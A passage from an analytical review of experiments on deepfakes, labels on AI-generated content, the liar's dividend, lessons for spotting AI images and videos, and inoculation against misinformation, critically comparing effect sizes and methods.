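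Deepfakes still influenced people who had been specifically warned that the video was fake. This result has probably dated the least, because people given that warning don't have to detect the fake themselves. It appeared with both the face swap and the generated video, but the two told different stories, so comparing them can't show whether realism makes the influence stronger.

### Labels on AI-generated content

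Social media companies now attach short labels to AI-generated posts. These labels can describe how an image was made ("AI-generated") or what is wrong with it ("false" or "misleading"). In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared such labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label.

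Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34. But "AI-generated" alone had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, while the other labels in the first experiment made people less willing to share it. Telling people that the post might deceive them seems to have mattered more than being precise about the technology.

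*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people and found a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Labels made people more likely to believe that content was AI-generated but did not significantly change engagement. The design affected how much people trusted the label. Both studies measured what people said they would do, so neither shows how they behave in a real feed, where they may not notice a small label.

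Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading images, so their results can't show whether the label "AI-generated" would also make people doubt a harmless illustration of a true story. They cite earlier work in which that label made news headlines seem less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false.

The absence of a label could also mislead people. Suppose that 10 of every 100 videos are fake and a platform labels 8 of them. Only 2 of the remaining 92 are fake, so viewers are right to trust an unlabelled video more. If the platform labels only 2, then 8 of the remaining 98 are fake, and an unlabelled video is almost as likely to be fake as one picked at random from all 100. Viewers therefore need to know how reliably the platform labels fakes.

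### Calling a real video fake

Falsely labelling a genuine video as a deepfake can make people doubt it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the real video averaged 0.97 on the question about whether it was a deepfake when it carried the specific warning, and −0.18 when it carried the generic one. In the third experiment, the false warning had no significant effect on belief or on judgements of guilt, so people don't always accept it.

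In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video of the EU politician Frans Timmermans talking about climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video a deepfake, and others read one that said it contained inaccurate claims. Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. Support for the policy didn't change. The deepfake accusation did no more damage than the milder one, and people found it less convincing. The size of the effect is uncertain because two groups that had seen the same material also differed significantly.

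Politicians have a reason to make such accusations themselves. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with 15,287 Americans between 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

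After scandals reported in text, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports one of these results as a drop from 44% to between 32% and 34% in the share of people who would not support the politician. After scandals caught on video, only blaming opponents raised support, and only in one of the two experiments that used video.

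*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a larger benefit with video. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

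The two studies disagree less than they seem to. One compared denial with an apology, which confirms the scandal, so a politician who denies it may look better by comparison even if nobody believes the denial. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Schiff and colleagues compared the claim with silence, which is a better test of whether calling a video a deepfake helps. But their participants found many of the videos somewhat familiar, and they ran their last experiment in November 2022, when fewer people had seen what AI could produce. Repeating the comparison with silence, using unfamiliar videos and today's viewers, would show whether real footage has become easier to deny.

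## Experiments that teach people to recognise AI-generated images and videos

People can know that deepfakes exist without knowing what one looks like, so several research teams have tried teaching the signs. Some have compared their lessons with general advice to be sceptical, which is the comparison needed to test the claim. Short lessons have helped people recognise AI-generated still images that contain visible flaws, but they have helped much less with video.

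### Specific tips against general ones

Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, showed Americans 40 headlines: 20 true ones with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI-generated images. One group first read three tips on spotting AI images: look for odd details such as extra fingers, check any writing for gibberish, and be suspicious of a sharp subject against a blurry background. A second group read three tips of almost the same length, adapted from Facebook's advice on false news: be sceptical, notice when a story plays on your emotions, and check whether images are authentic. A third group read nothing. The 1,012 people in the analysis rated each headline from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

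| Tips | Belief in false headlines | Belief in real headlines | Gap | Median d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Specific | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered people's belief in false headlines by 0.51 points, but also lowered their belief in real ones by 0.48. People became more sceptical but hardly any better at telling the two apart. The specific tips lowered belief in real headlines by about the same amount (0.50), but lowered belief in false ones by 0.73. So about two-thirds of that drop came from general doubt and the rest from better judgement.

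The improvement is real but small. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, a d′ of 0.25 means judging 55% of the headlines correctly, 0.30 means 56% and 0.40 means 58%. The improvement may be small partly because only half of the fake images contained any of the flaws described in the tips. The general tips were also a fairly demanding comparison, because they covered sensational wording and emotional language, which are signs of a false story, so simply telling people to be careful might have done worse.

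Reading times suggest that the two kinds of tips worked differently. People with specific tips spent a median of 12.3 seconds on each headline, against 10.5 for people with general tips and 10.3 for people with none. The general tips made people doubt more but look hardly any longer. The cues themselves may not explain the whole difference, because the specific tips came with a short introduction to AI-generated misinformation. Knowing that the picture might reveal a fake story could have helped by itself.

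Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, gave Americans a warning, tips on identifying deepfakes, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection. They also raised people's belief that they could handle deepfakes, the self-efficacy that Maddux and Rogers added to protection motivation theory. A week later, accuracy was still high in all groups, which leaves it unclear whether people given tips were still better at detecting deepfakes than people given only a warning.

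Older research on eyewitness memory, reviewed by Guo and colleagues, supports specific warnings. When people see an event and then hear misleading details about it, a warning that identifies those details protects their memory better than a warning that some details may be wrong. Such a warning is closer to labelling a particular video as fake than to teaching someone to recognise fakes. In a better parallel, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that explaining how false information continues to influence people after a correction worked better than mentioning that information isn't always accurate.

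### Five lessons about AI images

None of these experiments isolates the effect of plainly telling people what AI can do. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) came closest in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They recruited 1,200 Americans, analysed data from 1,112 of them, and compared five short lessons with no lesson.

The first lesson was a written list of cues to five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, a look that is too perfect, objects or lettering that make no sense, wrong shadows and reflections, and scenes that are culturally or historically out of place. The second paired the same cues with AI-generated pictures, including one of a man brushing his teeth while his reflection uses the wrong arm. In the third, people earned points for finding and clicking on the flaw in each of those pictures within 30 seconds. In the fourth,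 they judged ten practice images, half of them real, and learned after each one whether they were right, but not why.

The fifth group read a single paragraph explaining that AI learns from millions of example pictures, turns them into representations that only computers can understand, and picks up patterns in how people, objects and places look. It said that anyone can then request an image by typing a description, and it called the possibilities endless, giving made-up scenes and imitations of real people as examples. It didn't urge care or describe any flaws. About half of it covers how the technology learns, so it isn't purely a statement of what AI can do, but it is the closest to one in these experiments.

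Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. Geissler and colleagues later ran a smaller repeat of the whole study, with 561 people in the analysis and with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. The d′ and c values below are approximate for both studies because they are calculated from group averages, which gives slightly different values from calculating them for each person.

| Lesson | Fakes caught | False alarms | d′ | c | Fakes caught (repeat) | False alarms (repeat) | d′ (repeat) | c (repeat) |
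|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 | 68.5% | 16.7% | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Written cues | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 | 79.8% | 22.3% | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Illustrated cues | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 | 81.1% | 16.9% | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 0.24 | 77.7% | 25.2% | 1.43 | −0.05 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 0.38 | 69.2% | 15.0% | 1.54 | 0.27 |
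| Capability paragraph | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 0.31 | 71.8% | 19.8% | 1.43 | 0.14 |

In the main study, written cues raised detection by 7.5 percentage points and illustrated cues by 13. The capability paragraph raised it by about 3, which was not statistically significant. The paragraph may still have helped, because the study had a good chance of detecting a gain only if it was about 7 points or more. Detection also rose by about 3 points in the repeat study, but this time false alarms rose by as much, so people who had read the paragraph were no better at telling fake from real than people who had read nothing.

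The comparison between cues and capabilities is clearer. Illustrated cues beat the paragraph on AI's capabilities by nearly 10 points in the main study and by 9 in the repeat. Geissler and colleagues tested each lesson only against no lesson, but the gap in the main study is about four and a half times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Some of the gap may reflect effort, since people had five pages to work through on the cues and only one paragraph on the capabilities.

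The paragraph also had little chance to help in this test, because everyone, including the people who got no lesson, knew beforehand that some of the images would be AI-generated. A capability statement might matter more to someone who doesn't know such images exist and would never think to question one. The results are evidence against the idea that knowing what generators can do helps people identify AI-generated images, but the test didn't measure whether that knowledge prompts people to check an image they would otherwise have assumed was real.

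### How much of the gain was suspicion

In the main study, illustrated cues made people better at telling real images from fake ones (d′ rose from 1.28 to 1.49) but also more inclined to call any image fake (c fell from 0.35 to 0.09).

If the people with no lesson had become suspicious enough to raise as many false alarms as the people with illustrated cues, but their d′ had stayed the same, they would have caught about 67% of the fakes instead of 61.3%. By this estimate, suspicion accounts for about 6 points of the 13-point gain and better discrimination for about 7.

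A different method attributes more of the improvement to suspicion. If the people with no lesson had kept their d′ but adopted a c of 0.09, they would have caught about 71% of the fakes, so this method attributes 9 points to suspicion. But they would also have raised false alarms on 23% of the real images, more than the people with illustrated cues did. The first method is more useful for choosing between messages because it compares them at the same false-alarm rate.

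In the repeat, illustrated cues did even better. People caught 12.6 points more fakes and raised almost no extra false alarms, so by the first method practically the whole gain was better discrimination. Their c still fell, because it measures the threshold from a midpoint that moves when fakes become easier to tell apart. The two studies differ on how much the lesson increased false alarms, but in both it made people better at telling fakes from real ones.

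The game's results show how detection scores can mislead. In the repeat, detection rose by a significant 9 points, but false alarms rose by 8.5 points and d′ did not change, so the players had learned only to be suspicious. This is odd, because they saw the same cues and pictures as the people who simply read them.

Part of the reason may be that every picture in the game was fake and contained an error. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), whom Geissler and colleagues cite, trained people to spot synthetic faces and found that they became more inclined to call any face synthetic. They suspected this was because the training included no real faces. The table fits that explanation, since practice with feedback was the only lesson that included real photographs and the only one that didn't lower c in either study. But people who practised also didn't catch significantly more fakes, so it's hard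 to tell how strongly this supports the explanation. Showing each flaw next to a genuine photograph would be an easy way to test it.

### What happened to trust in real images

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved detection while maintaining trust in real images, but for illustrated cues, the main study doesn't support the claim about trust.

Geissler and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out every difference large enough to matter, set here at 5 percentage points in either direction. An ordinary test checks only whether a difference is too large to put down to chance. For illustrated cues, the plausible effects on real images ranged from a 1.3-point improvement to a 9.2-point loss. That range includes zero but extends well past a 5-point loss, so the study neither establishes that the cues did harm nor rules it out. Each person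 judged only five real images, which is too few for a precise answer.

Geissler and colleagues call the result inconclusive when they report it, but then count their hypothesis as supported. One of their own checks is evidence against their hypothesis. When they put back the answers about images that people had already seen or that had failed to load, the plausible loss ranged from 0.2 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero. But this is weak evidence of harm, because the check restored only 2–3% of the answers, which can't explain why the range became about 30% narrower.

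This uncertainty matters a great deal when fakes are rare. Among 1,000 images of which 10 are fake, people shown illustrated cues would catch 1.3 more fakes than people given no lesson. At the main study's rates, they would also mistake 39 more real images for fakes, or about 30 for each extra fake caught. At the repeat's rates, they would mistake only two more. The lesson would be well worth having at the repeat's rates but may not be at the main study's, and the evidence doesn't settle which rates to expect.

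The choice of images could also have reduced how often people called real photographs fake. The fakes included an explosion at the Pentagon, Paris covered in rubbish, and a girl taking a selfie with a bear. Most of the real photographs showed ordinary scenes, such as boys on a beach or women signing papers at a desk. Someone could therefore score quite well by calling every surprising image fake, and the cue about scenes that are unlikely in the real world encourages people to do this. Many real images in a news feed are surprising, so the same habit would produce more false alarms there than it did in the experiment.

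In Guo's study, both kinds of tips clearly reduced belief in real headlines, which gives some reason to worry. Geissler and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference between the two studies. Guo's participants judged whether a story was true, and could draw on its wording and their own prior beliefs, while Geissler's judged only whether an image was real. That may be right, but most people who come across a suspicious image online are in the same situation as Guo's participants.

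### Two weeks later

Of the 1,112 people in the main study, 764 came back after two weeks and judged a new set of images. People who had seen illustrated cues caught 68.4% of the fakes and people who had read written cues caught 68.1%, compared with 63.5% for people who had no lesson. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the repeat, the lead for illustrated cues was larger (77.5% against 68.9%) and statistically significant. The lesson probably still helps after two weeks, but by less than the full 13 points.

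Effects on behaviour were less consistent. In the main study, people who had seen the illustrated cues, played the game or read the capability paragraph were less willing than people with no lesson to share images they had correctly recognised as fake (for the paragraph, 8.8% against 14.7%). In the repeat, people who had seen the cues or played the game were again less willing (2.1% and 2.5% against 5.8%), but people who had read the paragraph were more willing (9.8%). None of these differences was statistically significant. Two weeks later, people who had read the paragraph were still more willing to share images they knew to be fake (11.7% against 2.7%), and this difference was significant. This is hard to explain and the groups were small, so these figures probably aren't a reliable guide to how any of the lessons affect sharing.

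### Lessons about video

Teaching people to recognise AI-generated video has been harder. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, tested 1,361 people in Switzerland on ten-second clips, some real and some high-quality deepfakes. Participants struggled to tell them apart by looking for visual flaws. A brief lesson had no direct effect, but how much it helped depended on viewers' media literacy and earlier experience with deepfakes.

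All three researchers had worked on an earlier Swiss study of deepfakes. Its summary, *Eyes and Ears on the Test Bench* (Karaboga, Frei and colleagues, 2024), has a section headed "Tips of little assistance, but familiarity with new media helpful," yet it advises readers to examine strands of hair, fingers and earrings. The advice may not hurt, but it's strange to recommend it after finding that tips barely help.

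Holmes, Somoray and colleagues write in *Fälschungen feststellen* that improving people's detection of deepfakes "has proven difficult." Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Hwang, Ryu and Jeong (2021) in which specific tips about deepfakes and general tips about disinformation both made a deepfake less credible, with no significant difference between them. Guo and colleagues also cite two 2023 studies, by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg and by Somoray and Miller, in which learning the characteristics of deepfakes did not improve detection. Bray's team used still images of faces, so the problem isn't limited to video.

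Guo and colleagues think the type of fake explains the pattern. A deepfake video usually alters a face in existing footage, so the hands, the background and any lettering are genuine, and most of the tips don't apply. An image generator that makes a whole scene can make errors anywhere in it. I find this plausible, but time may also matter.

A ten-second clip ends before most people could work through a list of flaws. Viewers can study a still image for as long as they like, but few search it systematically. Geissler and colleagues cite a study in which only 2% of participants did so without prompting, for example by zooming in, although it helped those who did.

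One recent experiment on political deepfakes looks more positive. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, compared a text message, a game and no preparation. Zhang explains in an article carried by ArcaMax that the text covered the threat and characteristics of deepfakes, and that the game challenged people to identify them. Participants then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or Donald Trump opposing them. Both the text and the game made the deepfake less credible to participants and made them more willing to debunk it.

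But nobody watched a genuine video, so both kinds of preparation may only have made people more suspicious, as Ternovski's notice seems to have done. The text message also combined a warning with cues, so its success doesn't show that either works better than the other.

### Whether the cues still work

These experiments on specific cues all date from 2025 or earlier, and the images are older than the papers. Geissler's fakes come from 2023 and 2024, and most of the example pictures in the illustrated lesson came from DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. So the results can't show how well the same lessons would work on images from 2026 generators.

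There are good reasons to expect these tips to work less well as generators improve. Wrong numbers of fingers and nonsensical text are less common than they used to be, according to PBS's guide to identifying AI-generated content. Guo and colleagues had already warned that some generators could write readable text, which undermines one of their three tips. Only half of their fakes contained a flaw that people had been taught to spot, and the improvement from teaching was small. If that share fell further, little of the improvement would remain. People who still rely on the old signs could even end up worse off, as could people who expect fake voices to sound robotic.

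The five kinds of flaw in Geissler's lesson probably won't disappear at the same rate. Developers have an incentive to fix hands and lettering because ordinary customers notice when they are wrong. Errors in shadows and reflections may last longer because people often miss them, even when they are physically impossible, but that also makes them poor cues. An implausible scene stays implausible however good the generator is, although implausibility is also the cue most likely to make people reject surprising but true news.

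Geissler and colleagues argue that their lessons will remain useful partly because they train general skills, such as visual discrimination and analytical judgement, which don't depend on any particular generator. Their results give this little support. The two lessons that named no flaws, practice with feedback and the capability paragraph, were the most likely to build a general skill, and neither raised detection significantly. The researchers also argue that many disinformation campaigns use cheap, lower-quality tools. This argument is stronger, but it holds only while those tools keep making mistakes that people can see.

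Longer training might improve detection even though a list of flaws doesn't. The University of Victoria reports that less than an hour of training improved people's detection of AI-generated faces by nearly 30%, and that a second team got the same result with new participants in another country. The faces came from StyleGAN, a generator that Nvidia introduced in 2018, and the researchers don't yet know whether the skill carries over to faces from other systems. Even a single hour of training is a lot to ask of the public, and if the skill doesn't carry over, people would need retraining with each new generation of software.

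Broader education could last longer. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) found that people with more digital literacy were better at telling true headlines from false ones with AI-generated images. They suggest that expanding existing courses may be more practical than designing new lessons for AI images. The finding is a correlation, so it may only mean that people who judge headlines well also tend to know more about the internet.

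A fairly simple experiment could show how much less useful the cues have become. Researchers could teach Geissler's illustrated cues to one group and give another a general warning, then test both on real photographs, 2024 fakes and 2026 fakes. They should also record which fakes contain a flaw covered in the lesson. If people improve only on those fakes, the lesson will lose its value as the flaws disappear. If they also improve on the other fakes, they have learned something more general, and Geissler and colleagues are right to expect it to last.

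## Pooled experiments and field studies on misinformation

Lessons on spotting AI images by their extra fingers or garbled lettering become less useful as image generators improve. Lessons about manipulation might last longer, because a frightening headline works much the same way whether a person or a program wrote it. Researchers have tested general warnings and lessons about manipulation on tens of thousands of people, mostly with news headlines and social media posts. Little of this work involves AI, but it includes the largest body of evidence on whether such messages improve people's judgement or only make them more suspicious.

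### General warnings and labels on particular stories

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared a general warning with labels on individual headlines. In May 2017 they showed 2,561 Americans nine political headlines laid out as Facebook posts, three of them true and six false. Some people first read a warning about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. Some saw four of the false headlines tagged as either disputed or rated false by two fact-checking organisations. Everyone rated each headline from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The table shows how much each message, on its own, changed the average rating.

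| Message | Tagged false headlines | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | – | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tag | −0.24 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| "Rated false" tag | −0.34 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them and had no clear effect on untagged ones. Without a tag, people judged a false headline at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. This fell to 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false". The general warning lowered belief in false headlines much less, and it lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones.

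The tags gave people the answer, as did Clark and Lewandowsky's warning that a particular video was a deepfake, so their advantage doesn't show that specific lessons are better than general ones. Tags are useful when someone has already checked the story, but people see most false stories before anyone has fact-checked them. The general warning also included advice on identifying false information, so it did more than tell people to be careful. The experiment therefore shows that a warning with a few broad tips can make people more suspicious without improving their judgement.

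The warning reduced belief in true headlines mainly among people who saw no tags. Among those who also saw "Rated false" tags, it left belief in true headlines almost unchanged (+0.02). Perhaps the tags showed people which headlines to doubt, so they had less reason to doubt the others.

Other evidence on tips is more favourable. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) cites an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2020) in which a short message helped people in the United States and India tell true news from false.

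Their own experiment tested whether naming a topic helps. They gave 1,105 Americans one of four messages or an article about a Rembrandt painting. Two messages covered false information in general, and two covered false information about the war in Ukraine. In each pair, one message was a conventional warning and the other added that most regular news can be trusted. All four messages included tips such as being sceptical of headlines. Participants then marked 16 statements as true, false or unsure. Half the statements were about Ukraine, and half were false.

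None of the messages changed belief in false statements, belief in true ones or the overall score. The Ukraine messages did no better than the general ones, even on statements about Ukraine. The tips may not have helped because participants lacked the knowledge to judge the statements. For example, 44% said they didn't know whether Chinese military convoys were entering Ukraine to support Russia, which was false, and being sceptical of headlines wouldn't have given them that information. The experiment could also have missed small effects. It was likely to detect a change in the overall score only if that change was more than about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Clayton's general warning had effects of about a tenth.

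Hameleers and van der Meer then added trust in the media to their analysis, a step they hadn't planned in advance. The Ukraine warning now lowered belief in false statements by 1.27 points on a scale from −8 to 8, and the general warning lowered belief in accurate statements by 1.26. These figures favor the specific warning, but they apply only to someone whose media trust score is zero, and the average score was 3.62. At average trust, the estimated drops are only about 0.2 points each. They are about 0.7 points at one standard deviation below average, while at one standard deviation above, belief rises slightly. Warnings may therefore affect distrustful people differently from trusting ones, but the evidence is weak, and neither warning improved the overall score.

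### What an inoculation contains

Inoculation is more specific than a warning to "be sceptical of headlines." It explains a manipulation technique and gives people a harmless example of it, following McGuire's idea of practice against a weakened attack. The best-known version is the online game *Bad News*. It casts players as creators of misinformation and teaches them six common strategies, according to *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

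Games work only on people willing to play them, so researchers have also made short videos. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested six. Three explained manipulation tactics: polarising content, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The other three explained logical fallacies: whataboutism (answering an accusation by accusing someone else), moving the goalposts (demanding different evidence after a challenge) and the straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument). Across two experiments, about 3,200 people watched one of these videos or one about freezer burn, then rated how manipulative they found a set of social media posts.

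All six videos made people rate the relevant manipulative posts as more manipulative, but only the polarisation and straw man videos made people better at telling manipulative posts from harmless ones by a statistically significant amount. The goalposts video seemed to make people distrust both kinds of post. Each group had about 400 people, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, so any gains from the other four videos were probably small. A message can explain a technique clearly, with an example, and still have much the same effect as a general warning.

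### Two pooled analyses that disagree

Pooling many experiments should reveal gains too small for one experiment to detect, if the experiments measured the right thing. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants and finds that inoculation makes people rate misleading content as 0.35 standard deviations less credible. But it covers only misleading content, so the whole effect could come from people becoming more suspicious of all content.

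Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?*, raised this problem by reanalysing experiments on two similar games, *Go Viral!* and *Bad News*. Where the true and fake news items were comparable, players became more likely to call both kinds false but no better at telling them apart. Stafford notes that Hoes and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in independently collected data.

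Inoculation researchers Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments and found that games and videos both helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which uses a shared control group to compare several treatments, even those never tested against each other. It finds that neither inoculation nor media literacy training (lessons in judging the reliability of information) improved discrimination, and that both made people more likely to answer "false."

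| | Simchon and colleagues | Network meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 33 | 30 |
| Participants | 37,025 | 30,530 (19,260 in the main analysis) |
| Source of the experiments | The inoculation researchers' own group | A search of four databases |
| Messages | Inoculation games and videos | Seven kinds of intervention, including inoculation |
| Task | Telling reliable from unreliable news | Telling true from false information |
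| Discrimination after inoculation | Better | No clear change in d′ (+0.002) |
| Suspicion after inoculation | No increase | Higher |

The network meta-analysis found a seemingly small increase in suspicion, of 0.10 on the response criterion. For someone who starts with a d′ of 1 and no leaning towards either answer, this means rejecting nearly four more of every 100 false items and nearly four more of every 100 true ones. Hameleers and van der Meer cite estimates that less than 1% of the information people receive is misinformation. At 1%, this person would reject about 100 more true items for each additional false one.

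### What could explain the conflict

The network meta-analysis contains much less evidence about inoculation than its total sample suggests. According to its supplement, only 729 people in the main analysis received inoculation, so the range of plausible effects on d′ is wide, from −0.13 to 0.14. A gain of 0.14 would take the person in the example above from 69% correct to about 72%. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. For media literacy training, the range (−0.002 to 0.161) is almost entirely on the side of a benefit.

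It also excluded many people who were unsure. To calculate d′, the researchers turned ratings into "true" or "false" answers. A rating at the midpoint of a scale, such as 4 out of 7, was neither, so they treated it as missing and excluded anyone who gave one. Overall, they lost 28% of participants. The problem may be worst for inoculation, because a check restricted to scales without a midpoint included nobody who had received it. If a lesson helps hesitant people most, this method would understate its benefit.

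Stanislaw and Todorov described how d′ can shift as people grow more suspicious. The approach used by Simchon and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. Stafford explains that their results form a curve that plots hits against false alarms at thresholds from very trusting to very suspicious. The curve for inoculated people was better along its whole length, which is hard to explain by suspicion alone.

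Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the researchers' own group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as using misinformation with unrealistically obvious signs, adding more of them wouldn't correct it. Stafford doesn't know of such a flaw and moved towards believing that inoculation works, but still sees room for doubt.

Lu and colleagues, who aren't part of that group, pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell credible information from misinformation by 0.20 standard deviations. Only 12 of the studies measured that ability, and they came from five articles. The group wrote at least two of those articles, so the result is not fully independent of its work.

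The choice of test items could explain much of the disagreement. Inoculation teaches people to recognise manipulation, which is different from recognising falsehood. Suppose 80% of a test's false items and 10% of its true ones use frightening language. Someone who rejects every item with frightening language would have a d′ of 2.1. If the figures in real feeds are 40% and 25%, the same rule gives a d′ of only 0.4. A test built from either mix of items would measure the skill correctly, but the skill would help people far less with the second mix.

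This fits the finding by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham that the games didn't improve discrimination when true and fake items were comparable. It also fits an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in which inoculation and prompts to think about accuracy improved people's judgement of what was accurate only when combined. People may need to recognise the manipulation and then separately consider whether the claim is true.

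*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a narrow benefit from an inoculation focused on accuracy. It helped people identify false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but not false statements that supported climate action or true statements on either side. People didn't start rejecting true statements, so they had learned something more precise than to distrust claims about climate.

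Inoculation probably makes people slightly better at telling true claims from false ones when the falsehoods use the techniques it teaches. It's much less clear that it helps with calm, well-written falsehoods, which a language model can produce as easily as alarming ones.

### Campaigns on YouTube and Instagram

People in experiments know they are being studied, but on social media they can scroll past a lesson in a second. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested inoculation under more realistic conditions by showing short videos as YouTube ads to Americans who watched political news. Within 24 hours, the researchers quizzed viewers on identifying the manipulation technique they had learned about. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers did about 5% to 10% better than the control group. Google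 has since shown these and similar videos to hundreds of millions of people.

In February 2025, van der Linden and colleagues showed 375,597 Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. Its example was a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer." One to ten days later, users saw a new headline and chose whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 people who answered after watching the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of 403 people in the control group.

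The 21-point gap is much larger than the one on YouTube, but it probably overstates the video's effect. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months to form a control group that never saw the video. In the other group, they quizzed only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those reached. People who watch that much of an advert about manipulation may already be better at spotting it. Respondents also chose whether to take the quiz, and fewer than 1% of those invited did.

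Even if the video caused the whole gap, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points, assuming it did nothing for people who stopped watching early. That could still be good value, because at the reported price of $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign would have cost less than a dollar for each extra person who could name the technique.

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that naming a technique is only a first step towards protection. The Instagram quiz had a single question, and fearmongering was always the right answer, so someone who had come to see fearmongering everywhere would have got full marks. The quiz also didn't test whether people would still believe an accurate but frightening warning, such as one about a dangerous medicine. The control group did worse than chance, which suggests that many people didn't know what the two terms meant. Some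 of the gain may therefore have come from learning the vocabulary.

The researchers recorded one kind of behaviour, clicks on a link to learn more about inoculation. People who had watched the video clicked 0.31% of the time, compared with 0.11% in the control group. The clicks show interest in the subject, but not whether anyone believed or shared less misinformation.

### Decay and reminders

Most experiments measure a lesson's effect too early to show whether it lasts. In Lu and colleagues' analysis, 35 of the 42 studies measured it immediately. The Instagram study, a rare exception, also measured it five months later. At that point, 66.4% of respondents in the video group chose the right answer, compared with 44.0% in the control group, a gap as large as before.

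This result is encouraging, but the researchers couldn't follow individuals, so the second quiz probably reached different people from the same two groups. Only 244 people from the video group answered it. If those who still remembered the video were more likely to respond, the effect would seem to last longer than it did.

Van der Linden and colleagues note that inoculation often wears off, and that how well people remember the lesson is one of the best predictors of how long it lasts. Short lessons about one technique tend to protect people for longer than lessons covering several, because they are easier to remember, but they protect against fewer techniques. A campaign may therefore have to choose between longer and broader protection.

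The network meta-analysis gives less encouraging evidence about decay than its summary suggests. At four weeks, inoculated people's d′ relative to the control group was 0.22 lower than it had been straight after the lesson. The summary reports that discrimination improved after three to four weeks, but the supplement shows that this estimate covers everyone, including people who had received no lesson, so inoculation didn't cause the improvement.

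Reminders can slow the decay. Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that "booster shots" designed to strengthen people's memory of an inoculation increased their long-term resistance to misinformation. This fits the idea that short notices work mainly as reminders. People should also be less likely to tune out an occasional booster than a fixed line under every chatbot answer.

### Better than nothing, or better than a warning?

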